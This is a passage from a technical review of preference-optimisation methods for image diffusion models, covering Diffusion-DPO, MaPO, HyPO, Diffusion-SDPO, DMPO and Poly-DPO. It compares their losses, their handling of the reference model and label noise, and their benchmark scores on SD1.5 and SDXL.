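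4. Do the same for the loser, and compute the Diffusion-DPO loss with $\tau_t$ in place of the random noise.

If the network's estimate at $x_t$ equals $\delta_t$, as the definition requires, then its error is

$$\tau_t - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) = \frac{a_t}{b_t}\,\big(x_0(t) - x_0\big)$$

So the error is only the gap between the picture the target would have made from this latent and the one in the dataset. Training narrows this gap for winners relative to losers. With random noise, the error also includes whatever part of that noise the network could not have predicted. Lu and colleagues describe Diffusion-DPO as a crude version of their method that replaces $\delta_t$ with a random draw.

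The change clearly improved results on SD1.5. For the HPDv2 test prompts, the median PickScore (times 100) was 20.72 for the original model, 21.27 after Diffusion-DPO and 21.89 after InPO. Lu and colleagues used SFT before InPO to get that last score, but InPO without SFT still scored 21.76. Training with InPO took 57.6 GPU hours, compared with 204.8 for Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, images from InPO beat those from Diffusion-DPO in 59% of comparisons by PickScore and 66% by HPS, but only 47% by CLIP score. In a user study with 16 participants, people also preferred the InPO images.

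Using more inversion steps raised the PickScore on SD1.5 slightly, from 21.83 with 3 steps to 21.89 with 10 and 21.96 with 30, although training with 30 steps took more than twice as long as with 10. This is roughly what one would expect if matching the target's own noise is what helps, although HPS didn't rise as steadily. Strengthening the prompt's influence during inversion made the results worse, which Lu and colleagues attributed to numerical errors.

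It is less certain that InPO works because it repairs a mismatch between generators. Lu and colleagues motivate inversion mainly by the problem of sparse rewards, where a single judgement on a finished picture has to guide a thousand noise levels. That problem exists whichever generator made the picture. A direct test would be to train SD1.5 on pairs of its own images, once with InPO and once with Diffusion-DPO. If inversion mostly compensates for images from another generator, InPO's advantage should shrink there. Lu and colleagues used only Pick-a-Pic v2 and didn't run this comparison. Inversion also can't supply missing comparisons. It gives the target better noise for A and B, but the data still contain no direct information about C and D.

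Their baselines contain some evidence against the strongest form of the view, because SDXL improved even though other models had made the training pairs. Plain Diffusion-DPO, with random noise and no correction, raised SDXL's median PickScore on the same prompts from 22.76 to 23.13 and its HPS from 28.61 to 29.17. SDXL is a close relative of some of the models that made the pairs, so this doesn't show that Dreamlike pairs would help FLUX.

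## The view that the training objective is at fault

Another possibility is that the images are good enough but the loss uses them badly. A person's choice between two Dreamlike images might then contain information useful for training FLUX that Diffusion-DPO fails to extract. Critics object that the loss measures every change against a frozen reference model, which may itself rank the two images the wrong way round. They also object that it depends only on the gap in denoising error between the preferred and rejected images, so it can fall while the model gets worse at denoising both.

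### A reference that favours the loser

Hong, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference*, make the case against the reference model. They start from what DPO training achieves when it works, which is that the winner's probability grows by a larger factor than the loser's, both relative to the reference:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x_0^w|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^w|c)} > \log \frac{p_\theta(x_0^l|c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^l|c)}$$

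Moving the reference's terms to the right gives

$$\underbrace{\log p_\theta(x_0^w|c) - \log p_\theta(x_0^l|c)}_{\text{target's margin}} \;>\; \underbrace{\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^w|c) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^l|c)}_{\text{reference's margin}}$$

Hong and colleagues state this as an average over all pairs and whole denoising paths, but the same reasoning applies to a single pair. They argue that because the finished model generates pictures without the reference, its own probabilities should favour the winner. That requires the target's margin to be above zero, whereas DPO only pushes it above the reference's margin.

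If the reference gives the winner a much lower probability than the loser, its margin is negative, and the target can have a higher margin while still favouring the loser. Hong and colleagues call this reference-chosen mismatch, because the chosen image is foreign to the reference. In reference-rejected mismatch, the loser is foreign to the reference, so the target's margin is positive before training begins, and they expect training to add little.

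Some invented numbers show how far reference-chosen mismatch can go:

| Log-probability | Winner | Loser | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −120 | −100 | −20 |
| Target after training | −115 | −105 | −10 |

The winner has gained 5 and the loser has lost 5, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the sigmoid's input is $0.5 \times 10 = 5$. The loss has dropped from 0.69 to about 0.007, and the pair has almost no further effect on training. Yet the loser is still $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the winner.

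According to the theory behind DPO, this is the intended result. A sigmoid input of 5 means a reward gap of 5, and the ideal model $p^*$ for that gap has a margin of exactly $-20 + 5/0.5 = -10$. The margin is still negative because the objective penalises leaving the reference, which strongly favours the loser. Lowering $\beta$ weakens that penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same reward gap would give the ideal model a margin of $+30$, in favour of the winner.

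It is also doubtful that a model should always give the preferred image the higher probability. Fine detail is hard to denoise, so a picture of a crowded market will usually have a higher denoising error than one of an empty sky, whichever people prefer. If users clicked on the more detailed picture, the reference model's margin would be negative mainly because of the detail, not because of users' taste.

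The argument is weaker for the Dreamlike pair because the inequality contains only the *difference* between the reference's two log-probabilities. Lowering the reference's values from −120 and −100 to −1,020 and −1,000, and the target's values by the same 900, leaves the loss unchanged. FLUX may assign both Dreamlike pictures extremely low probabilities, but if those probabilities are about equal for winners and losers on average, the reference's margin is close to zero and neither case applies. The argument is stronger for HPDv2, where one picture's source may be much closer to the target than the other's.

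### Training without a reference

Hong and colleagues' remedy, margin-aware preference optimisation (MaPO), drops the reference model. Write $\ell^w$ and $\ell^l$ for the target's own denoising errors on the winner and the loser, averaged over noise levels. Leaving aside how the two terms weight the noise levels, the loss in the 2024 version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MaPO}} = \ell^w - \beta \log \sigma\Big(T\,\big[\varphi(\ell^w) - \varphi(\ell^l)\big]\Big), \qquad \varphi(\ell) = \frac{\ell}{e^{\ell}-1}$$

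The first term is ordinary SFT on the winner. The second is a Bradley-Terry comparison with $\varphi$ as the score, and $\beta$ is now the weight of that comparison. The score $\varphi$ approaches 1 as the error approaches zero, and falls towards 0 as the error grows. An error of 0.10 gives a score of 0.951 and an error of 0.15 gives 0.927. Because the score stays between 0 and 1, training can't widen the gap between winner and loser without limit, whereas with DPO it can. Without the frozen copy, MaPO also took 14.5% less time than Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic v2 and used 17.5% less peak memory.

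To test MaPO under strong mismatch, Hong and colleagues built two artificial datasets, each from 1,000 prompts sampled from Pick-a-Pic v2. They first used GPT-3.5-Turbo to reduce each prompt to its core content.

- For *Pick-Style*, SDXL made the winner from the core prompt with a request for a Disney-style or pixel-art image in front, and the loser with a request for a realistic one. This was meant to produce reference-chosen mismatch.
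- For *Pick-Safety*, they took prompts about women. SDXL made the winner from the plain prompt and the loser from the same prompt with a request for sexual content in front. This was meant to produce reference-rejected mismatch.

They then trained SDXL on these pairs with MaPO, Diffusion-DPO and SFT on the winners, and had GPT-4o compare the results. For Pick-Style, they used 100 new prompts that did not mention the style. GPT-4o preferred MaPO to both alternatives in more than 73% of comparisons for cartoons and in nearly all for pixel art. MaPO even beat the original SDXL when SDXL's prompt requested the style, in 66% of comparisons for one style and 83% for the other. For Pick-Safety, they used prompts designed to provoke unsafe images. GPT-4o judged MaPO's image safer than Diffusion-DPO's in 87% of comparisons and safer than SFT's in 92%.

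These differences are large, but it is less clear that the reference model caused them. If the reference was limiting Diffusion-DPO, a smaller $\beta$ should have helped. Hong and colleagues tried values from 2,500 down to 50 on the cartoon pairs, and the model still picked up only faint traces of the style. They concede that the size or quality of the training set may be partly responsible. *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference* (Hong, Paul and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, adds that a smaller $\beta$ also weakens the push towards the winners. That is plausible, but it suggests that this push matters at least as much as the reference. MaPO has a separate term for it, and SFT, which only pushes towards the winners, also did better than Diffusion-DPO on the cartoon pairs. Because MaPO both removes the reference and adds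 this term, comparing it with Diffusion-DPO doesn't show how much each change contributed.

The Pick-Safety result is even harder to explain by the inequality. Suppose the reference's log-probabilities are −100 for the safe winner and −120 for the loser. The DPO loss still starts at 0.69, and training still widens the gap. A loss that uses only the target's own margin starts close to zero, because the target's log-probability is already 20 higher for the winner. Dropping the reference should therefore weaken training on such pairs, yet MaPO won easily. MaPO may have won because it changed SDXL more than Diffusion-DPO did.

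The images in these datasets also come from the model being trained. SDXL made both images in every pair, including the cartoons. It could already draw cartoons on request, so the training only had to teach it to draw them without being asked. Pick-Style therefore isolates a change of style. A Dreamlike pair differs from FLUX's pictures in much more than style, and may show things that FLUX would not produce for any prompt.

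MaPO's advantage mostly disappears on real human choices. The next table gives average scores for SDXL after training on Pick-a-Pic v2, with values from the 2026 version in brackets where they differ.

| Model | Aesthetic score | HPS v2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 6.03 | 30.0 | 22.4 |
| SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | 6.03 | 31.1 | 22.7 (22.9) |
| SDXL with MaPO | 6.17 (6.34) | 31.2 | 22.5 (22.9) |

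On PickScore, the metric trained on Pick-a-Pic users' choices, Diffusion-DPO scores higher than MaPO in the 2024 version and ties with it in the 2026 version. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared the publicly released versions of Diffusion-DPO and MaPO with the original SDXL and found a wider gap. Diffusion-DPO's images beat SDXL's on PickScore 73% of the time, while MaPO's did so only 54% of the time. On the aesthetic score, the figures were 51% for Diffusion-DPO and 68% for MaPO. MaPO also ranked higher in human votes on Imgsys, a public site where anonymous users compare image generators. In June 2024 it was 7th of 25, while SDXL was 18th and Diffusion-DPO 20th.

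Hong and colleagues expected a small gap because they class Pick-a-Pic v2 as mildly mismatched with SDXL, since variants of SDXL made some of its images. The result fits their theory, but it would also fit a theory in which the reference model hardly matters.

### Keeping the reference where it helps

Researchers could look for a better reference instead of dropping it, but work on language models suggests that this has limits. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call a pair "pessimistic" if the reference gives the loser the higher probability. They counted such pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences between written answers, using three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the reference: the base model, one after SFT, and one after preference training with SimPO, a method that needs no reference. The stronger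 versions produced fewer pessimistic pairs, but about 45% of pairs were still pessimistic with the SimPO version.

Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so 45% is a poor score for a model trained on people's preferences. Answer length may explain part of it. Every extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer, so a longer preferred answer can get a low probability for that reason alone. Detailed pictures pose much the same problem.

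Yuan and colleagues call what happened in the example with −120 and −100, where the pair stopped influencing training too early, "premature satisfaction". In their own example, the reference's margin is −3, the target's margin is −1 and $\beta$ is 1. The DPO gradient for this pair has a weight of only 0.12, although the target still ranks the loser above the winner. Without the reference, the weight would be 0.73.

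Their method, HyPO, makes one change to DPO. Write $m_\theta$ for the target's margin and $m_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference's. Where DPO has $\beta(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})$ inside the sigmoid, HyPO has

$$\beta\,\big(m_\theta - \max(0,\, m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

HyPO treats the reference model as neutral on pairs where it favours the loser, and otherwise uses its preference as usual. For the trained target in the image example, the sigmoid's input would be −5 instead of +5 and the loss about 5 instead of 0.007, so training would continue to adjust the model on that pair. Across two instruction-following benchmarks, HyPO achieved an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO.

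HyPO treats the two kinds of mismatch differently, whereas MaPO drops the reference for both. HyPO's approach fits the algebra, since the reference does no obvious harm when it already favours the winner. Yuan and colleagues also stress that the reference keeps training stable and that methods without one tend to be less robust. But their experiments were on text, and pushing every winner's probability above the loser's is riskier for images if denoising error depends heavily on detail.

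### A loss that only sees the gap

The second criticism would hold even with a perfect reference. Suppose the denoising error starts at 0.10 on both the winner and the loser, and training raises it to 0.12 on the winner and 0.15 on the loser. The changes are $\Delta^w = 0.02$ and $\Delta^l = 0.05$. If the combined factor in front is 100, the sigmoid's input is $-100 \times (0.02 - 0.05) = 3$. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, even though the model has become worse at denoising the winner.

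Raising the error on the losing picture is an easy way to lower the loss. Long pre-training has already made the error on ordinary pictures low, so it is hard to lower further but easy to raise. The same parameters denoise both pictures, and two pictures for the same prompt often have much in common, so changes that raise the error on the loser are likely to raise it on the winner too.

In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that this happens in practice. When they trained SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2 with ordinary Diffusion-DPO, the gap widened as intended, but the errors on both winners and losers tended to rise. The preference scores climbed at first and then levelled off or fell. After long training, the pictures showed oversaturated colours and damaged textures.

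This kind of failure can happen without training data from another generator. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, CogVideoX-2B collapsed even though it had made all the training videos itself.

Diffusion-SDPO, Fu and colleagues' method (different from importance-sampled DPO), limits how much the loser can influence each training step. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of $\Delta^w$ and $\Delta^l$ with respect to the model's parameters. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\Delta^w - \lambda \Delta^l$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the loser, changes the winner's error by approximately

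$$-\eta\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \lambda\, g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

If $g_w \cdot g_l$ is zero or negative, pushing the loser's error up doesn't raise the winner's, and any $\lambda$ is safe. If it is positive, the winner's error stays the same or falls only when

$$\lambda \le \frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w \cdot g_l}$$

Computing this bound directly is slow, because each gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. Fu and colleagues use the model's outputs instead. With $e_w$ and $e_l$ for the differences between the predicted and the actual noise on the two pictures, they set

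$$\lambda_{\text{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|e_w\|^2}{e_w \cdot e_l}$$

and limit the result to between 0 and 1. When $e_w \cdot e_l$ is zero or negative, $\lambda_{\text{safe}}$ is 1 and the loser counts in full. The constant $\mu$ is a safety margin for the error of the approximation. If $\|e_w\|^2$ is 1, $e_w \cdot e_l$ is 0.8 and $\mu$ is 0.6, for example, the loser's gradient counts for half. The shortcut costs almost nothing, at 184 seconds per training step against 183 for plain Diffusion-DPO. The version with full gradients took 314 seconds and scored about the same.

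The table shows scores on the HPDv2 test prompts, with PickScore and HPS multiplied by 100.

| Method | SD1.5: PickScore | SD1.5: HPS | SD1.5: ImageReward | SDXL: PickScore | SDXL: HPS | SDXL: ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 20.88 | 26.97 | −0.05 | 22.90 | 29.00 | 0.90 |
| MaPO | 21.24 | 27.60 | 0.33 | 22.93 | 29.34 | 0.97 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 27.43 | 0.17 | 22.88 | 29.27 | 1.02 |
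| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 21.74 | 28.27 | 0.62 | 23.08 | 29.38 | 1.03 |

The safeguard clearly improved SD1.5 and slightly improved SDXL. It also helped on Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter transformer model, which Fu and colleagues trained on a separate set of about 33,000 pairs for generating and editing images. Its HPS rose from 29.86 to 29.97 with plain Diffusion-DPO and to 30.82 with the safeguard.

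On SD1.5, the gain may come mostly from giving losers less weight. Fu and colleagues set $\mu$ to 0.9 there, which cuts the loser's weight to a tenth of the estimated bound and brings the method close to training on winners alone. Plain SFT on the winners did about as well in their tests, with a PickScore of 21.68 and an ImageReward of 0.66. This doesn't explain the gain on SDXL, where SFT made the model worse and the safeguarded method improved it. So the model does seem to learn something from comparisons with losers, provided they don't worsen its fit to the winners.

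As Fu and colleagues acknowledge, the guarantee that the winner's error never rises holds only for very small steps. The shortcut also only approximates the bound. The derivation covers one pair at a time, but each training step averages over 2,048 pairs, and the update for one pair can raise the error on another pair's winner. In their plots, however, the average error on winners fell early in training and stayed low.

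MaPO is partly protected against the same failure because its first term is the winner's error itself. In the example above, that term would rise from 0.10 to 0.12. This may explain part of MaPO's success on Pick-Style, and the explanation doesn't involve the reference model.

### What happens when the reference moves

If a fixed reference limits the target's improvement, periodically replacing the reference with a copy of the current target should help. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried this with SD1.5 in the published version of *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*. They had noticed that plain Diffusion-DPO stays very close to the pre-trained model, and suspected that it misses better solutions further away. So they copied the target into the reference every 16, 32 or 64 training steps.

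This ruined the model when it ran unchecked. The implicit reward gap kept growing, but the denoising error grew too, and the pictures got worse. More frequent updates did more damage.

The example with the errors suggests why. After the winner's error has risen to 0.12 and the loser's to 0.15, copying the target into the reference makes those values the new baseline. The loss goes back to 0.69, and it can fall again if the errors rise to 0.14 and 0.20. After each update, the loss no longer counts the earlier rise in the winner's error. With a fixed reference, the loss still counts that rise, though only relative to the rise in the loser's error.

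Kang and colleagues stop updating the reference once it has moved a set distance from the pre-trained model. They estimate this distance by measuring how much higher the reference's denoising error is than the pre-trained model's on a small sample of winners. In practice, this limits how much the denoising error on winners can grow, much as Fu and colleagues' method does. They also train more often on the early steps of generation, when the picture is still mostly noise, and give those steps more weight. The table gives average scores for SD1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic v2 test prompts.

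| Method | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.36 | 27.19 | 0.32 |
| Diffusion-DPO with $\beta$ lowered from 5,000 to 1,000 | 21.26 | 27.16 | 0.23 |
| Capped reference updates | 21.88 | 27.63 | 0.58 |
| Capped updates and more weight on early steps | 21.93 | 27.84 | 0.65 |

Capped updates account for most of the gain. Lowering $\beta$ did not help, as Hong and colleagues also found with cartoons, and raising the learning rate fivefold made the model collapse. Resetting the reference to the pre-trained model whenever it went too far raised the PickScore only to 21.50. Letting the reference move therefore seems useful, but only within limits. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model would learn preferences best with no anchor.

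In the 2025 version of the paper, Kang and colleagues took 5,000 Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs that the models had not trained on and checked whether the implicit reward was higher for the winner, as it should be according to the theory. For the public Diffusion-DPO version of SD1.5, it was higher in 48% of pairs, which is about chance. Their own method reached 60%. Noise in the measurement may pull both figures towards 50%, but the 60% shows that a better result was possible. Diffusion-DPO had still improved the pictures on every metric they used, apparently without learning to tell winners from losers in new pairs. It may have learned some general improvement, such as stronger colours, that raises scores on those metrics.

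### Which preferred pictures a model covers

Li and colleagues, in their paper on divergence minimisation, find a different fault in the loss. They show that, under certain conditions, training with Diffusion-DPO is equivalent to minimising the *forward* KL divergence from the ideal model $p^*$ to the target. They would minimise the *reverse* KL divergence instead:

$$\text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*}\left[\log \frac{p^*(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\right] \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p^*(x)}\right]$$

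The choice of training objective matters only if the target model can't match the ideal model exactly. Suppose the ideal model makes mostly photographs and watercolours, and almost never an unattractive mixture of the two. A more limited target model can either make all three or make mostly photographs.

| Model | Photographs | Watercolours | Mixtures | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
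| Ideal | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread out | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Concentrated | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.18 | 0.46 |

The forward divergence heavily penalises a target that lacks something the ideal makes often, so it is lower for the spread-out model. The reverse divergence penalises a target for making what the ideal rarely makes, so it is lower for the concentrated model. Li and colleagues illustrate this with small diffusion models that generate points on a plane, where the desired distribution is a mixture of Gaussians (several bell-shaped clusters). After training with Diffusion-DPO, the points spread out between the clusters, while after training with their method, the points gathered in the main cluster.

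Their method, DMPO, uses the same sigmoid input as Diffusion-DPO. Call it $u$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = \sigma(u)\log\frac{\sigma(u)}{1-\alpha} + \sigma(-u)\log\frac{\sigma(-u)}{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant. It is lowest at $u = \log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, which is about 4.6 for $\alpha = 0.01$. Beyond that point a wider gap raises the loss again, whereas the Diffusion-DPO loss goes on falling however wide the gap becomes.

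Li and colleagues report that DMPO had the best PickScore with every base model and set of test prompts they used. When Fu and colleagues implemented DMPO themselves on SD1.5, it only matched Diffusion-DPO's PickScore of 21.31, though its ImageReward was higher. The error on winners again drifted upward during training. The DMPO loss doesn't prevent this, because $u$ still depends only on the gap between $\Delta^w$ and $\Delta^l$. When Fu and colleagues added their safeguard, the PickScore rose to 21.82, the highest they measured for SD1.5.

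The argument about forward and reverse divergence also offers little guidance on Dreamlike pairs. Li and colleagues' result assumes that the reference model generated the preference data, so it doesn't cover data from another generator. A toy model that generates points on a plane shows that the two losses can behave differently, but it doesn't show that forward KL is what limits a large image generator.

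### Whether distance between generators matters

None of these experiments varies the distance between source generator and target model while holding the rest fixed. The 2026 version of the MaPO paper comes closest, in an experiment where Hong and colleagues drew 20,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2 and generated new images with FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX, to train SDXL. Two vision-language models rated the images on a ten-point scale, and only images rated above 5 went into the final pairs. The pairs covered three tasks: depicting people from a particular culture, avoiding unsafe content, and drawing cartoons.

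This time the pairs came from a different generator, and some of what they contained transferred. With the cultural pairs, SDXL learned to depict East Asian faces from FLUX's pictures. Diffusion-DPO did roughly as well as MaPO on these pairs, although it improved more slowly as the training set grew. The gap was larger for safety and largest for cartoons. With 5,000 cartoon pairs, the model trained with MaPO drew landscapes in the cartoon style, but the one trained with Diffusion-DPO did not do so properly.

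Hong and colleagues also measured the mismatch between the model and the training data for each task. They compared pictures from the two using DINOv2, a network that turns images into vectors, and treated low similarity as high mismatch. Of the three tasks, culture had the lowest mismatch and cartoons the highest, so MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO grew with the mismatch. They conclude that the penalty for moving away from the reference model does more harm the greater the mismatch.

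But all three tasks used FLUX.1-schnell as the source and SDXL as the target. Only the task changed, and tasks differ in other ways too. Redrawing every picture as a cartoon is a bigger change than altering the faces in some of them, so a method that moves the model further will have an advantage on the cartoon task whatever the source. Three tasks are also few data points for a correlation. The synthetic pairs test whether SDXL can learn a requested property, which is easier to transfer than the mixed reasons behind people's clicks.

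Fu et al. and Kang et al. both train SD1.5 and SDXL on the same Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs, and their corrections help SD1.5 more. This difference may not be due to the targets' distance from the models that generated the images, because SD1.5 is also the weaker model and has more to gain from almost any training, and Dreamlike, one of the main sources, is a fine-tuned version of SD1.5.

To separate these effects, an experimenter could keep the prompts, annotators and target fixed and vary only the source of the pictures. The annotators would judge pictures from SDXL, Dreamlike and FLUX, and the experimenter would then train SDXL on each set with plain Diffusion-DPO, with MaPO and with the safeguard. If foreign pictures harm training because of the reference model, MaPO's advantage should grow from SDXL to Dreamlike to FLUX. If the main problem is that the loss depends only on the gap, the safeguard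 should also help with SDXL's own pictures. If every method does worse on the foreign sets by about the same amount, changing the loss is unlikely to be enough.

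## The view that the images and labels are too poor

Old preference data could also fail for reasons unrelated to which model made the pictures. The winner of a Pick-a-Pic pair is the better of two pictures from 2023 or earlier, at 512 to 768 pixels, and a model like FLUX can often beat both. FLUX can't learn what an excellent picture looks like from such a pair, however the loss is changed. The labels may be poor too. If one picture has better composition and the other has finer detail, the dataset still records a single winner, and the next user may choose the other picture. Labels like these would limit any model trained on them, including Dreamlike itself.

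Li and colleagues make the fullest case for this view in *ViPO*. They argue that contradictory labels are the main reason models trained with Diffusion-DPO stop improving as the data grow. They propose a modified loss for the old data and a new dataset of a million pairs.

### Mixed winners

In *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization*, Liang, Yuan and colleagues compare two generated pictures for the prompt "A cat jumps on a dog". The winner arranges the animals correctly, but its details are worse than the loser's, with the cat's leg fused into the dog's body. Diffusion-DPO can't separate layout from detail, so it rewards the fused leg along with the layout. A picture like this is a mixed winner, better on one quality and worse on another.

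Mixed winners are a different problem from reference mismatch, although both can make a pair "conflict" with what the target should learn. A pair of FLUX's own pictures can have a mixed winner, and a Dreamlike picture can beat another Dreamlike picture in every respect while looking nothing like FLUX's work. Better labels would help with mixed winners but would not make the pictures more like the target's.

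### How often the labels conflict

Li and colleagues scored the Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs with five automatic metrics: PickScore, ImageReward, HPS v2, the aesthetic score and the CLIP score. All five ranked the same picture higher in only 20.79% of pairs. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same metrics to pick out "clean" pairs, those where all five scored the picture the person chose higher. They found 176,999 such pairs out of 851,293, which is also 20.79%. The two teams share members, so this is probably one count described in two ways.

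Some of the remaining 79% of pairs have good labels. Suppose that every pair had one picture that was better in all respects, that people always clicked on it, and that each metric independently picked it 73% of the time. All five metrics would then agree with the click in $0.73^5$, or about 21%, of pairs. In reality the metrics' errors overlap, and some of the disagreement surely comes from mixed winners, where each picture is better in some respects, since the aesthetic score ignores the prompt and the CLIP score doesn't. But we can't tell from the 20.79% figure how much of the disagreement comes from mixed winners and how much from mistakes by the metrics. Liang and colleagues consider the true rate of disagreement between general and aesthetic preferences hard to measure.

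*VisionReward* (2024) reports scores for 10,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs on 18 fine-grained qualities. It finds biases on several, both in the pairs and in the images SDXL made after Diffusion-DPO training, so the faults in the data seem to carry over to the trained model.

In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed 25 participants a pair of Pick-a-Pic images for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration", and 18 preferred the image recorded as the loser. Zhang and colleagues think some such labels are mistakes and others reflect genuine minority tastes. We can't tell how common either is from a single pair chosen as an illustration.

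One experiment measured the damage from wrong labels by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of the Pick-a-Pic v2 pairs and training two target models with ordinary Diffusion-DPO.

| Labels flipped | ImageReward, SD1.5 | ImageReward, SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.66 |

Each flipped label should cancel roughly one correct label, so flipping 20% of the labels should remove about 40% of the training signal. For SD1.5, Zhang and colleagues calculate that it removed 52% of the gain from Diffusion-DPO. Wrong labels therefore do harm even when the images stay the same. But Zhang and colleagues point out that random flips mostly weaken training, whereas real minority labels may cluster on certain prompts or styles and push the model in a particular direction.

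Liu and colleagues explain the harm from mixed winners mathematically. Take one quality, say composition. In a share $p_a$ of the pairs the winner has the better composition, and in a share $p_c$ it has the worse one. Measure how much each pair's update helps composition, counting harm as negative, and write $m_a$ and $m_c$ for the average size of the update in each group. *Learning from Noisy Preferences* contains a proof that

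$$\text{variance} \;\ge\; p_a\, p_c\, (m_a + m_c)^2$$

With shares of 70% and 30% and updates of size 1, the average push is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ towards better composition, and the variance is at least 0.84. The inequality alone doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that training becomes unstable and settles on a worse model. Each training step averages over hundreds of pairs, and if their updates point in roughly similar directions, most of the variance cancels and the push of 0.4 remains. Mixed winners would then slow the learning of composition but not reverse it.

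As a remedy, Semi-DPO first trains the model on the clean pairs only. The partly trained model then relabels the other pairs separately at each noise level, because a picture's layout forms early in generation and its details form late, so one picture in a pair can have the better layout and the other the better details. On GenEval (multiplied by 100), SD1.5 scored 47.31 with Semi-DPO and 43.00 with Diffusion-DPO, but the scores for SDXL were nearly the same, at 58.41 and 58.02. GenEval is a fairer test here than metrics such as PickScore and ImageReward, which Semi-DPO had already used to help choose the clean pairs.

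### Poly-DPO

Li and colleagues keep every pair and every label, and change how strongly each pair acts on the model. Write $p$ for the probability that the model assigns to the recorded winner. The Diffusion-DPO loss is then $-\log p$, which expands into a series:

$$-\log p = (1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-p)^3 + \dots$$

Poly-DPO changes the weight of the first term from 1 to $1+\alpha$, so the loss becomes

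$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Poly-DPO}} = -\log p + \alpha\,(1-p)$$

With $u$ for the sigmoid's input, its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{Poly-DPO}}}{\partial u} = -(1-p)(1+\alpha p)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is ordinary Diffusion-DPO. The table gives the size of the gradient for three values of $\alpha$.

| Probability $p$ given to the recorded winner | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 8$ | $\alpha = -1$ |
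|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the model disagrees with the label) | 0.90 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 (the model is undecided) | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 (the model agrees with the label) | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

Ordinary Diffusion-DPO gives the largest gradients to the pairs where the model's preference most contradicts the label. If the model has learned something sensible from the rest of the data, many of those labels will be mistakes or reflect unusual tastes. With $\alpha = 8$, the gradient is largest at about $p = 0.44$, where the model has almost no preference between the two images. Li and colleagues describe a positive $\alpha$ as giving less weight to extreme cases, which is true only in relative terms, because every pair's gradient grows.

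Of the ten values of $\alpha$ tried, from −1 to 10, $\alpha = 8$ worked best for training SD1.5 on Pick-a-Pic v2. The next table shows GenEval scores (multiplied by 100) after training on that dataset.

| Target | No preference training | Diffusion-DPO | Poly-DPO | Gain over Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 42.34 | 43.00 | 49.87 | 6.87 |
| SDXL | 55.63 | 58.02 | 60.34 | 2.32 |

Much of the gain came from giving each object the right property, as in "a red cup and a blue plate". SDXL's score for this rose from 18.50 with Diffusion-DPO to 31.00 with Poly-DPO, although its counting got slightly worse.

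The Diffusion-DPO scores come from the publicly released models, so the two sets of training runs may differ in other ways. Poly-DPO also starts with gradients five times as large, because every pair begins at $p = 0.5$. Bigger steps alone probably don't explain the result, since Kang and colleagues saw SD1.5 collapse when they raised Diffusion-DPO's learning rate fivefold.

This success also weakens the case against the old data. Poly-DPO used the same images and labels as Diffusion-DPO, so Pick-a-Pic v2 contained useful information that the standard loss did not use. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) extracted more of it by concentrating the loss on the regions and noise levels where the two images differ most, especially regions tied to words in the prompt. In a blind study, people preferred images from SDXL trained this way to those from Diffusion-DPO in 63% to 71% of comparisons.

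Li and colleagues also tested pairs that are too easy. They fine-tuned SD1.5 on winners from their new dataset, then shuffled the losers at random among the pairs, so that for a prompt about a beach, a picture of a beach might beat a picture of a cat. The labels were correct, but the model learned little from them. With ordinary DPO, it soon became overconfident and only learned to reproduce the winners. A negative $\alpha$ raised its HPS score by shrinking the gradient on pairs it already ranked with confidence. Something similar could happen with real pairs from two generators of very unequal quality.

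### A million newer pairs

The new dataset, ViPO-Image-1M, has a million pairs at 1,024 pixels, in five categories of 200,000. Vision-language models (models that take both pictures and text as input) chose most of the winners. Each category has its own recipe:

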